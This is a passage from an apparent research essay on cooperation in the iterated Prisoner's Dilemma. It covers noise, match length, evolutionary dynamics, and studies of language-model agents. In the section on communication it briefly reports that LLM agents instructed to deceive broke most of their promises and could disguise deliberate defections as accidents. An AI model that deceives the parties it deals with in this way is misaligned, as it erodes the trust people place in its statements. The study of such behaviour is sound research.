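| Tit for Tat | 3 → 3.01 | 1 → 1.02 | 3 → 2.25 | 3 → 2.25 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 3 → 3.97 | 0.5 → 0.54 | 3 → 2.25 | 3 → 2.95 |

Most of the sixteen entries barely change, but five change by at least 0.75 points. One of the five is a gain, for Win-Stay Lose-Shift against an unconditional cooperator. When Win-Stay Lose-Shift defects by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another mistake switches it back to cooperating. Its cooperation rate against this opponent therefore drops from 100% to 50%.

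In a pool with equal numbers of the four strategies and no mistakes, Tit for Tat and Always defect tie for first place at 2.50 points a round, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift is third with 2.38. Adding 1% errors, without changing the pool or either program, drops Tit for Tat to third place with 2.13 and raises Win-Stay Lose-Shift to second with 2.43. Tit for Tat's cooperation rate also drops, from 75% to 50%.

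Mistakes can also make the ranking of two strategies depend on the pool. Without mistakes, Win-Stay Lose-Shift can't outscore Tit for Tat against any mixture of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. With a 1% mistake rate, it scores higher when cooperators make up more than about a third of the mixture.

### Noisy tournaments

In the early tests, more forgiving strategies did better than Tit for Tat. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a noisy tournament with 13 strategies. Tit for Tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. A year later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of 100 strategies in which higher scorers became more common. Strategies close to constant defection did best at first, then one close to Tit for Tat spread, and finally Generous Tit for Tat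 displaced everything else.

Nowak and Sigmund reached a different conclusion in their next paper, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. They ran simulations that also included mutation, and attributed the success of Win-Stay Lose-Shift to its ability to correct mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators. They thought it seemed more robust than Tit for Tat.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replied that Win-Stay Lose-Shift "is not robust". Both verdicts can be right, because they come from different opponent pools. In the table above, the strategy earns nearly 4 points from an unconditional cooperator and about half a point from an unconditional defector, so its standing depends heavily on how many of each it meets.

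Wu and Axelrod preferred either generosity or a third repair, contrition. A contrite version of Tit for Tat doesn't retaliate when the co-player is punishing it for its own accidental defection. In the example above, A would accept B's defection in round 11 and cooperate in round 12. B would also cooperate in round 12, copying A's cooperation from round 11. The two players would then lose 2 points between them because of the mistake. With generosity they lose 3 points on average, and with Win-Stay Lose-Shift they lose 5.

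Which repair works best depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition even better against players that had. But contrition works only if the player at fault knows that its move went wrong, a limit that matters for agents that communicate. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection and retaliates, A has no mistake to make up for, so the retaliation continues.

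### Old entries under new conditions

In their reproduction of Axelrod's second tournament, Knight and colleagues also ran the original 63 entries with a 1% chance that any move comes out wrong. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and the ranking changed substantially, with several entries moving from the middle to the top. Borufsen's k42r came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than average, and Tit for Tat in 70%.

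This result doesn't necessarily contradict Bendor and colleagues, whose successful strategies cooperated more than their partners, because the pools were different. Generous Tit for Tat was not among Axelrod's entries. Knight and colleagues concede that the test isn't entirely fair, because many entrants would have written some form of error correction if the rules had mentioned errors. The run is good evidence that the original ranking depended on error-free play, but weaker evidence about how to design an agent for a noisy setting.

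Some of the old programs perform surprisingly well when agents make mistakes. When Knight and colleagues added noise to their largest tournament, the best rank of any original entry rose from 16th without noise to fifth at a 1% error rate and third at 5%.

Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern in cooperation rates with a larger sample. They drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran tournaments with and without noise. Without noise, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher (a correlation of 0.32 between cooperation rate and placing). When up to 10% of moves were accidentally flipped, they tended to finish lower (a correlation of 0.30 in the opposite direction). The researchers suggest that winners may be cautious about accidental flips, or that strategies not built for noise may keep retaliating after one.

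They nevertheless advise being more generous when there is noise, but their data support this only in a limited sense. Noise makes forgiveness less harmful and a complete lack of it riskier, but across this pool more forgiveness still doesn't mean a better result. In a regression across all the strategies, cooperating after a co-player's defection is associated with a worse placing in both settings, though the effect is much smaller with noise (a coefficient of 0.06, against 0.30 without). The winners of standard tournaments include a group that almost never forgives, while the winners of noisy tournaments include no such group.

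### How much noise counts as noise

An earlier version of the same study shows how much the range of error rates matters. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) drew the error rate for each noisy tournament at random from between 0 and 1. At a rate of one half, every strategy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and at a rate of 1, every strategy does the opposite of what its designer intended. So in about half of the noisy tournaments, agents were more likely to make the opposite move than the one they chose.

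| Error rates included | Noisy tournaments | First three places | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | about 11,400 | Grumpy; e; Tit for Two Tats | outside the top 15 |
| Below 0.5 | 5,661 | MEM2; Spiteful Tit for Tat; Nice Meta Winner | 4th |
| 0.1 or lower | about 1,150 | DBS; Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05; Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | outside the top 15 |

Each list ranks strategies by their median placing. Glynatsi and Knight point out that the leaders of their first list are there because of error rates above one half, and they also provide the second list. The two lists of 15 have no strategy in common. The last row comes from the 2024 version, which sensibly limits the error rate to values that researchers commonly use. Only two of its top 15 strategies, Spiteful Tit for Tat and Fool Me Once, are also in the second list.

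One set of simulations could support three different answers about which strategies do well under noise. The forgiving Tit for Two Tats ranks third in one list. Another list has the unforgiving Grim in fourth place and Always defect in 15th.

Even small differences in the error rate can change which strategy wins. DBS, the leader in the last row, is designed for noise and builds a model of its co-player's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a tournament of 176 strategies with 5% noise, repeated 50,000 times, and DBS won about three-quarters of the repetitions. With its default settings, it doesn't win at 1% noise. One of those settings is the amount of noise to expect, so its result at a given error rate depends partly on whether someone has tuned it for that rate. Glynatsi and colleagues overstate DBS's record when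 they say it won every noisy tournament it entered. They report a median placing of first, which requires winning only about half of them.

### Noise in language-model agents

A mistake is easy to define for a program like Tit for Tat, because its code specifies the intended move. Language-model agents can make several kinds of mistakes, some of which don't resemble a random switch between cooperating and defecting.

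A model may make an error of perception by misreading a message or losing track of the history. It may also choose a move but fail to carry it out because a call to an outside tool fails, which may delay the move or prevent it. Sampling is harder to classify. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can cooperate in one run and defect in another from the same history. A co-player can't tell this from an accident. But the model has no intended move apart from the one it samples, so it seems better to treat sampling as part of the agent's strategy, like the random forgiveness in Generous Tit for Tat, and to report the sampling settings.

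Replies that the test software can't interpret are a different problem, because the designer decides what they count as. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches in which the software asks once more after an unreadable reply and then records a defection. This rule can turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse. If two Tit for Tat players are matched, the first failure makes them take turns defecting, the next one leads to mutual defection, and no further failure can get them out. In a long enough match they average 1 point a round, compared with 2.25 when errors can change moves in either direction. Ten rounds are too few for this to matter much unless unreadable replies are common. Still, a model that formats its answers badly will look less cooperative than it is, and recording a cooperation instead would bias the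 score the other way.

Some recent tests add noise deliberately. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) flips 10% of moves in some of its matches between programs written by language models. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) do the same in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, with agents that choose each move as they play. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B-it, a small open model, played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be, so about six moves were flipped per match. The agents could send each other messages in one condition but not in the other.

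In one match without messages that the paper describes, an agent defected in round 6 to test its co-player. The two then retaliated in different rounds, much as a pair of Tit for Tat players would, and by round 20 both had permanently stopped cooperating. The first defection was deliberate, so this isn't a pure case of an error echo. In a match with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

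The pattern holds beyond these two matches. Agents told only to maximize their own payoff returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the agents' moves with strategies in the Axelrod-Python library. Agents that couldn't send messages most resembled harsh variants of Tit for Tat, while those that could resembled more forgiving variants.

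Only honest messages repair mistakes. Agents with instructions to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and noise lets such an agent pass off a deliberate defection as an accident. Every condition in the experiment had flipped moves, so the results can't show how much of the silent agents' trouble came from the noise and how much from the model's tendency to defect.

Communication delay is another disturbance that a designer can control. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had language-model agents play a continuous version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with varying delays. As the delay grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being instructed to. With very long delays, the cycles of exploitation became less frequent and mutual cooperation recovered. A test that compared only no delay with a very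 long one could miss the drop in cooperation at intermediate delays.

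## How match length changes the result

Accidental defections do more damage in long matches than in short ones, but match length matters even when nobody makes a mistake. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player cooperates only to influence the co-player's later moves. Changing the number of rounds, or what the players know about it, therefore changes how much a player can gain by defecting.

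### A known last round

Suppose both players know that a match lasts exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in round ten can affect a later round, so each earns more by defecting, as in a single game. In round nine, both can foresee that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. By this argument, which game theorists call backward induction, two self-interested players defect throughout and earn 10 points each, although they could have earned 30 each by cooperating.

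The argument for defecting requires stronger assumptions as it moves back from the last round. Defecting in round ten is best whatever the co-player does, but defecting in round nine is best only if it doesn't affect the co-player's move in round ten. Against Tit for Tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. So the best strategy depends on the opponent even when the players know which round is last.

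In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use backward induction. They matched Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with one another and with copies of themselves. When the prompt gave the game's length as at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four never defected. GPT-5 therefore took only the first step of backward induction, and the other four didn't take even that step, though it requires no beliefs about the co-player.

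### How likely the next round must be

If the match goes on after each round with probability δ, no round is certain to be the last and backward induction has nowhere to start. Cooperation can then pay, provided that δ is high enough. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a player who always cooperates with Grim expects R/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects at once gets T in the first round and at most P in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

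$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Tit for Tat needs a higher continuation probability because it forgives. A player can defect once, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then return to mutual cooperation. This gains T − R immediately and loses R − S in the next round, if there is one. The defection doesn't pay if

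$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S} = \frac{5-3}{3-0} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Defecting permanently against Tit for Tat stops paying at one half, as it does against Grim, so two thirds is the value that matters.

These thresholds are low, corresponding to matches that average two rounds for Grim and three for Tit for Tat. But they show only that a player facing one of these strategies can't gain by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues point out that, in repeated play generally, unconditional defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The thresholds also don't show how either strategy will score against a mixed pool.

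### Axelrod's hidden endings

Entrants in Axelrod's first tournament knew that each match would last 200 rounds. For the second, he drew five match lengths in advance, and Knight and colleagues note that the players did not know them. Four were 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. Steady cooperation earned 3 points a round and an average of 453 points a match, so the average length was 151 rounds and the fifth must have been 156.

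In a simulation that Axelrod based on the tournament, successful programs became more common. The economist John Nachbar objected that the game still had a finite number of rounds. In a finite Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. If the simulation had started with every possible strategy, the survivors would never have cooperated.

In his review of Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore agrees that Axelrod ran the wrong game by mistake. But he argues that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the results, because none of the 63 entries was programmed to exploit the end of the game. He adds that Bruce Linster repeated the simulations with an infinitely repeated game and got results close to Axelrod's.

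This is a good defense of the results, but it makes them depend on the pool. The finite ending did little harm because nobody had entered a program that could exploit it. Such programs do well when they know the match length. DoubleCrosser, a strategy in the Axelrod-Python library, defects in the last two rounds. It ranked 14th by median placing in the fixed-length tournaments that Glynatsi and Knight ran with 195 strategies, but it isn't among the top 15 when matches end at random.

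Players' knowledge of when a match will end matters more than whether the software has fixed its length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier description of its own experiment, which said that matches varied in length and had a known maximum. Every match actually had 15 rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number but nothing about the end. The models cooperated in roughly 89% to 95% of their valid moves through the last round. This would contradict backward induction if they had known which round was last, but it can be equilibrium play when the ending is hidden and the players think another round is likely enough.

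### Tournaments that end at random

Glynatsi and Knight also ran about 11,400 tournaments in which each match could end after any round, with the chance of ending drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each tournament. Always Defect had the second-best median placing, behind Fortress4, and most of the other leaders were also defecting strategies. The winners typically cooperated in less than 10% of their moves. Strategies that cooperated more tended to place worse (a correlation of 0.71), the reverse of the pattern in fixed-length tournaments without noise.

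The range of ending probabilities partly explains this. In half of the tournaments, each match had a more than one-half chance of ending after each round, so matches lasted fewer than two rounds on average and cooperation was not worthwhile even against Grim. The ranking changes completely when only the longer matches are counted.

| Tournaments included | Number | First three places | Always defect | Grim |
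|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chance of ending | about 11,400 | Fortress4; Always defect; Better and Better | 2nd | outside the top 15 |
| Chance of ending below 0.1 | 1,139 | Evolved FSM 16; Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05; MEM2 | outside the top 15 | 9th |
| Chance of ending below 0.1, with error rates below 0.5 | 568 | Always defect; Better and Better; Aggravater | 1st | outside the top 15 |

No strategy is in the top 15 in both of the first two rows. The last row shows that heavy noise can return defectors to the lead even when matches are long.

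Very short matches can't fully explain why defectors lead. Glynatsi and Knight found that the leading defectors already dominated once the chance of a match ending after each round reached about 0.1. That leaves a continuation probability of about 0.9, well above the minimum that either Grim or Tit for Tat needs to sustain cooperation. They describe the pattern as consistent with the folk theorem, the result that cooperation can be an equilibrium when future rounds are likely enough. The theorem explains why defectors gain as matches get shorter, but not why they lead at 0.9.

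The likely reason is that the pool contains many strategies that a defector can exploit. Consider a pool of only Tit for Tat and Always cooperate, with matches that average n rounds. Tit for Tat earns 3n points from either opponent. Always defect earns 5n from an unconditional cooperator and n + 4 from Tit for Tat. It therefore comes out ahead when the share of unconditional cooperators is above

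$$\frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}$$

| Chance of ending | Average rounds | Share of unconditional cooperators above which Always defect beats Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 49% |
| 10% | 10 | 44% |
| 20% | 5 | 38% |
| 33% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |

Few of the 195 strategies cooperate unconditionally, but many react slowly or not at all. When the chance of ending is 10%, about half of all matches are over within seven rounds. In those matches, a strategy that needs seven rounds to identify a hostile co-player is as easy to exploit as one that never retaliates. Random doesn't react however long the match lasts, which is why Grim outscored Tit for Tat against it in Axelrod's first tournament. Glynatsi and Knight didn't test this explanation directly, which they could have done by removing the slow and unresponsive strategies and rerunning the tournaments.

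### How language models respond

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments with three probabilities of a match ending after each round, and told them the probability before each move. Each tournament began with two copies of each of ten fixed strategies and two models. It ran for five phases, and agents that scored well in one phase became more numerous in the next. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

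| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

A 75% chance of ending means a continuation probability of 0.25, below both thresholds. Gemini switched to defecting and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance but still chose to cooperate because this could build trust if the game went on.

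A strategy that starts by cooperating can cooperate more often in shorter matches without changing, because more of its moves are opening moves and it has less time to retaliate. Against Always defect, for example, Tit for Tat would cooperate in 10% of its moves when the chance of the match ending after each round is 10%, and in 75% when it is 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that GPT-4o mini became an almost pure cooperator, but its higher cooperation rate in shorter matches doesn't show that. Its rule seems to have stayed much the same, since it cooperated after 16% of exploitations in the longest matches, 19% in the middle condition and 17% in the shortest.

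Gemini clearly changed its rule, since in the shortest matches it defected even after mutual cooperation. The size of the change is harder to judge because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the ending probability as some strategies multiplied and others disappeared.

Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by not using opponents. To estimate each model's strategy, they asked it 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They then repeated the questions with ending probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The strategies of Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after exploiting its co-player and after mutual defection.

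Adapting to the ending probability didn't make the strategies better in game-theoretic terms. Llama played Grim at all four probabilities, and Grim is an equilibrium strategy at each, though only barely at 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 adapted in the expected direction, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four.

Like Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Claude's unchanging strategy is weak against constant defectors because it cooperates again after mutual defection. If the match never ends, a defector earns as much against it as a cooperator does. If the match might end, the defector does slightly better, because it earns 5 in the first round before earning 1 in the second.

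In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In repeated play with one partner, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1.86 at a continuation probability of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9, on a scale where 1 means everyone defects and 2 means everyone cooperates. The differences are small and show no trend, and the researchers call repeated play insensitive to the continuation probability.

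The scoring method limits what the comparison can show. It reduces the effect of luck by playing a fixed number of rounds (15 in the main experiments) and weighting each round by the chance that a real match would reach it. Lowering the continuation probability changes the prompt and also gives early rounds more weight. If cooperation rises or falls during a match, the score can therefore change when the models' behavior doesn't, or stay the same when it does.

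*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also barely reacted to the continuation probability, although it affects human cooperation in repeated games more than any other parameter.

### What insensitivity could mean

A model may keep cooperating at the same rate because it has no reason to change. With CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold continuation probability is one half for both Grim and Tit for Tat. All three tested values are above it, so a player that understood the game perfectly could behave the same way in all three conditions. Among these experiments, only Payne and Alloui-Cros's condition with a 75% chance of ending after each round falls below the threshold for Grim, and the two models behaved in opposite ways in that condition.

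The model may also not be trying to maximize its points. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt explains how points add up but doesn't include an instruction to earn as many as possible. When they added that instruction, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. The missing instruction can't explain the CoopEval result, because CoopEval's prompts include it.

Familiarity with the game is harder to rule out. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Tit for Tat appear so often in print that a model could recognize the game and repeat the standard advice without considering the ending probability. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that such familiarity may explain why their models did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in other games, though they suggest the game's simplicity as another possible reason. Their prompts omit the game's name and use neutral labels for the moves, but a model could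 still identify the game from the payoffs.

Gemini could have recalled that short matches favor defection, because that lesson is as much a part of the published literature as Tit for Tat is. On this point, I am not convinced by Payne and Alloui-Cros's argument that memorization would help little in their tournaments because the endings were uncertain and some opponents were other language models.

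The analysis of the models' explanations is more useful. When a match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 63% of sampled moves when its explanation mentioned the time horizon and in 82% when it didn't. Considering the time horizon may have affected the choice, but a model that was going to defect anyway might also mention the horizon to justify it.

Unfamiliar payoffs are a better test of whether a model is relying on recall. Pal and colleagues used nonstandard payoffs and increased in eleven steps the amount a player loses by cooperating. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 moved to harsher strategies as this loss grew, which a model repeating one memorized answer would not do. Claude kept the same strategy until a player lost as much by cooperating as the co-player gained.

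None of these studies varied the payoffs and the ending probability together, though doing so would separate calculation from recall more cleanly. With the standard payoffs, Grim can't sustain cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.4. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers the minimum probability required to 0.25, so Grim can then sustain it. A model that weighs future rounds has a reason to treat the two games differently, even though both are recognizably the Prisoner's Dilemma and have the same chance of another round.

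## What happens when successful agents multiply

Most of the tournaments described so far kept the opponent pool fixed. In practice, people copy agents that do well and drop those that do badly, so an agent's success changes which opponents it meets next. Payne and Alloui-Cros built a five-phase version of this process into their tournaments of language models, but most of what researchers know about it comes from simulations with simple programs. After the first phase, the weights in an agent's score are determined by earlier scores, and therefore depend on the starting weights.

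### The replicator rule

Let x_i be the share of a population that uses strategy i. If agents meet at random, strategy i earns on average

$$f_i = \sum_j x_j\,u(i,j)$$

which is the weighted score S(a) with population shares as the weights. The replicator rule then gives the share in the next generation:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

When a strategy scores 10% above the population average, its share of the population grows by 10%, while a strategy that no agent uses stays at zero. Researchers call these changes replicator dynamics.

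Take a population of only Tit for Tat and Always defect, with ten-round matches. As before, two Tit for Tat players earn 30 points each, two defectors earn 10 each, and in a mixed match Tit for Tat earns 9 and the defector 14. If Tit for Tat has a share x, the average scores are

$$f_{TFT} = 30x + 9(1-x) = 9 + 21x, \qquad f_{D} = 14x + 10(1-x) = 10 + 4x$$

Tit for Tat scores higher if 17x > 1, so it spreads if it starts above 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, and dies out if it starts below. The threshold is low because Tit for Tat scores 16 points more than a defector would against a Tit for Tat player, and only 1 point less against a defector. With n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which for 200 rounds is 1/397.

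With the same two programs playing ten-round matches under the same rules, Tit for Tat can spread or decline depending on its starting share. If it starts at 10% of the population, it passes half in generation 13 and exceeds 99% by generation 20. If it starts at 5%, it is down to 2.8% by generation 20 and still falling.

An end state's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. Here the boundary between the two basins is a Tit for Tat share of 1/17, so 94% of the possible starting mixes lead to universal Tit for Tat and the rest lead to universal defection.

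Axelrod gives a slightly lower figure, 1/21, for matches that also average ten rounds, but he considers a different case, in which a few Tit for Tat players enter a very large population of defectors and meet each other more often than they would by chance. They outscore the defectors, however few they are, if more than 1/21 of their matches are with one another, so the outcome also depends on who meets whom.

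### Unconditional cooperators can save the defectors

With a third strategy, the starting mix matters in a less obvious way. The table shows results under the same rule, again with ten-round matches, for populations that may also contain Always cooperate.

| Always cooperate | Tit for Tat | Always defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | Tit for Tat takes over |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | Always defect takes over |
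| 70% | 20% | 10% | Defectors reach 80% in generation 11, then Tit for Tat takes over |

Tit for Tat wins from a 10% share when everyone else defects, but loses from the same share when most of the others cooperate unconditionally. The defectors earn 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and multiply quickly. By generation 8, defectors make up 88% of the population and the unconditional cooperators are nearly gone, but Tit for Tat's share has fallen just below 1/17, which is too small for it to recover.

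In the last row, enough Tit for Tat players survive while the defectors multiply. The defectors then run out of players to exploit, and Tit for Tat players earn more from each other than the defectors earn from anyone left.

### Axelrod's thousand generations

Axelrod ran this process on the 63 programs from his second tournament, starting with equal shares. He calls the simulation ecological because the shares change but no new program can enter.

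The eleven lowest-ranking programs lost half their share within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third of the ranking had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink. Tit for Tat led throughout, and at generation 1,000 it was still growing faster than any other program.

Paul Harrington's program had come eighth in the tournament and was the only one of the top fifteen that was not nice. It is a variant of Tit for Tat that defects on move 37 to test the co-player's response, then defects more and more often unless the co-player retaliates at once. For about 200 generations its share grew along with those of the successful nice programs, so a report on only the first 150 would have counted it as a success. Then the programs it exploited became scarce, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct.

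Axelrod concludes that doing well against weak programs is eventually self-defeating, as it was in his simulation and is in the last row of the table above. But in the row before, the defectors still win after eliminating the weak programs, because by then they have also reduced the retaliating strategy below the share it needs.

### Binmore's objections

In his review, Binmore points out that this kind of simulation can settle only on an equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to choose one of the 63 programs. That game has many equilibria, and the starting mix of programs determines which one the simulation reaches.

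In Linster's rerun, when all the programs started with equal shares, a mixture of them survived. Tit for Tat was the most common, with a little over a sixth of the population. When Linster systematically tried the other possible starting mixes, Tit for Tat had the largest final share in only about a quarter of cases. This is a much weaker result than the usual story suggests, though still far better than one would expect from a typical entry among 63.

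Binmore also writes that Axelrod tried six starting mixes and that Tit for Tat was the most numerous strategy at the end in five. In Axelrod's book, however, those six trials are the reweighted versions of the second tournament, in which no strategies multiplied, so they can't show how much the starting mix affected the outcome of the thousand generations.

Linster's *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* also replaced the 63 programs, using every finite automaton with at most two states to avoid any bias from Axelrod's preliminary tournament. Each state has a fixed move, and the co-player's last move determines which state comes next. Tit for Tat, Grim and Win-Stay Lose-Shift are all such automata. Binmore reports that from a wide range of starting mixes, Grim ended up as more than half of the population.

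Binmore takes this as evidence against Axelrod's advice to be forgiving. It is good evidence that the advice doesn't hold for every pool, but even a complete list of simple machines is only one possible pool. Tit for Two Tats, for instance, needs three states, so Linster's limit excludes it. Grim's success is also weak evidence of how much cooperation survives, since Grim and Tit for Tat always cooperate with each other.

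### Strategies that open by exploiting

Binmore's other main objection concerns new entrants. In 1987, Axelrod let strategies mutate and recombine in 40 simulations of 50 generations each. In 11 of the simulations, strategies that tried to exploit their co-players were thriving at the end. Axelrod thought that these strategies owed their success to opponents that were easy to exploit, and that they would have died out in longer runs.

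Daniel Probst later ran very large numbers of much longer simulations, without a binding limit on how complex a strategy could be. According to Binmore, Probst found the reverse. Simple reciprocators like Tit for Tat did well early on, but the exploiters won in the long run.

Tat for Tit is the simplest of the successful exploiters. It defects until the co-player defects too, then cooperates until the co-player defects again. This is Win-Stay Lose-Shift starting with a defection. It defects in every round against an unconditional cooperator, but against a copy of itself it defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the match.

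Axelrod answered his critics with the argument about easy victims. Binmore accepts it for a population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and Tit for Tat, provided no new strategies enter. (Even there, whether it holds depends on the starting mix, as the table shows.) But he says it fails if Tat for Tit replaces the unconditional defectors, because a population entirely of Tat for Tit can sustain itself without victims.

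The arithmetic supports him. In ten rounds, two Tat for Tit players earn 28 points each. When Tat for Tit meets Tit for Tat, they fall into a three-round cycle in which each exploits the other once and both defect once, and they end with 23 and 18 points. Tit for Tat therefore spreads only if

$$30x + 18(1-x) > 23x + 28(1-x), \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{10}{17}$$

To spread, Tit for Tat needs a starting share of 1/17 against unconditional defectors and 10/17 against Tat for Tit. Lengthening matches to 200 rounds lowers the first threshold to 0.25%, but the second only to just over 50%.

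Wu and Axelrod tried to answer the case for Win-Stay Lose-Shift by adding Tat for Tit and three other strategies to the original 63 and rerunning the ecological simulation. Tat for Tit did not take over. Binmore objects that this shows only that the starting mix was outside Tat for Tit's basin of attraction, the set of starting mixes from which it would take over, and I think he is right.

However, the dispute is narrower than Binmore's term "mean machines" suggests. A population of Tat for Tit cooperates in 90% of its moves in ten-round matches and in 99.5% over 200 rounds. Probst's results count against the claim that evolution favors strategies that never defect first, but they don't show that cooperation collapses. The average cooperation rate at the end of a run would hardly distinguish a population of Tat for Tit from one whose strategies never defect first, although an unconditional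 cooperator would earn nothing in a ten-round match in the first population and 30 points in the second.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

Once one strategy has taken over completely, whether it can remain dominant depends on which newcomers arrive and on what counts as resisting them. Axelrod calls a strategy collectively stable if no single newcomer can score more against it than it scores against itself. Tit for Tat is collectively stable when another round is likely enough.

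Biologists use a stricter test, which John Maynard Smith introduced. Strategy a is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy b, either

$$u(a,a) > u(b,a), \quad\text{or}\quad u(a,a) = u(b,a)\ \text{ and }\ u(a,b) > u(b,b)$$

The second condition covers newcomers that do as well as the residents. Tit for Tat fails it because an unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else in a Tit for Tat population, so selection doesn't remove it.

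Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the infinitely repeated game if every strategy can arise by mutation. In their example, as Linster describes it, two newcomers enter a population of Tit for Tat players at once: Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its co-player, and Tit for Two Tats. In ten rounds against Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat earns 25 points because the two take turns retaliating, while Tit for Two Tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27. Both earn 30 against every other player, so Tit for Two Tats outscores the residents. As it spreads, Suspicious Tit for Tat can spread too, because it earns 32 points against Tit for Two Tats.

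Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware showed that no finite mixture of strategies is stable in this sense either. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) proves a related theorem about strategies that look back only one round. If such a strategy always leaves its next move partly to chance, some other strategy can almost always invade it. The exceptions are strategies that fix the co-player's score.

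Boyd and Lorberbaum suggested that mutation won't produce every possible strategy, so cooperation based on reciprocity may still flourish. The theorem shows that for any resident strategy, some combination of newcomers can invade, but it doesn't show how long that combination will take to appear.

A single unconditional cooperator can eventually make a population of Tit for Tat players vulnerable to defectors. In a population of 100, it scores the same as the others, so the number of unconditional cooperators drifts up and down by chance. They have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over, and about a 1 in 45 chance of passing 4/9 of the population. Beyond that share, a defector would score higher than the residents in ten-round matches. Whether defectors then take over or only spread for a while depends on how many Tit for Tat players are left.

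Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen call this indirect invasion. A neutral mutant, which gains nothing itself, makes it possible for a mutant that does gain to invade. Their general conclusion is the title of one of their papers, *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*.

Mistakes can make this easier or harder. With 1% errors and long matches, an unconditional cooperator outscores the residents of a Tit for Tat population, so it can spread without drift. In a Win-Stay Lose-Shift population, it earns only about half as much as the residents, so unconditional cooperators can't spread and make the population vulnerable to defectors. Defectors can still invade this population directly, though, because they score slightly more than the residents.

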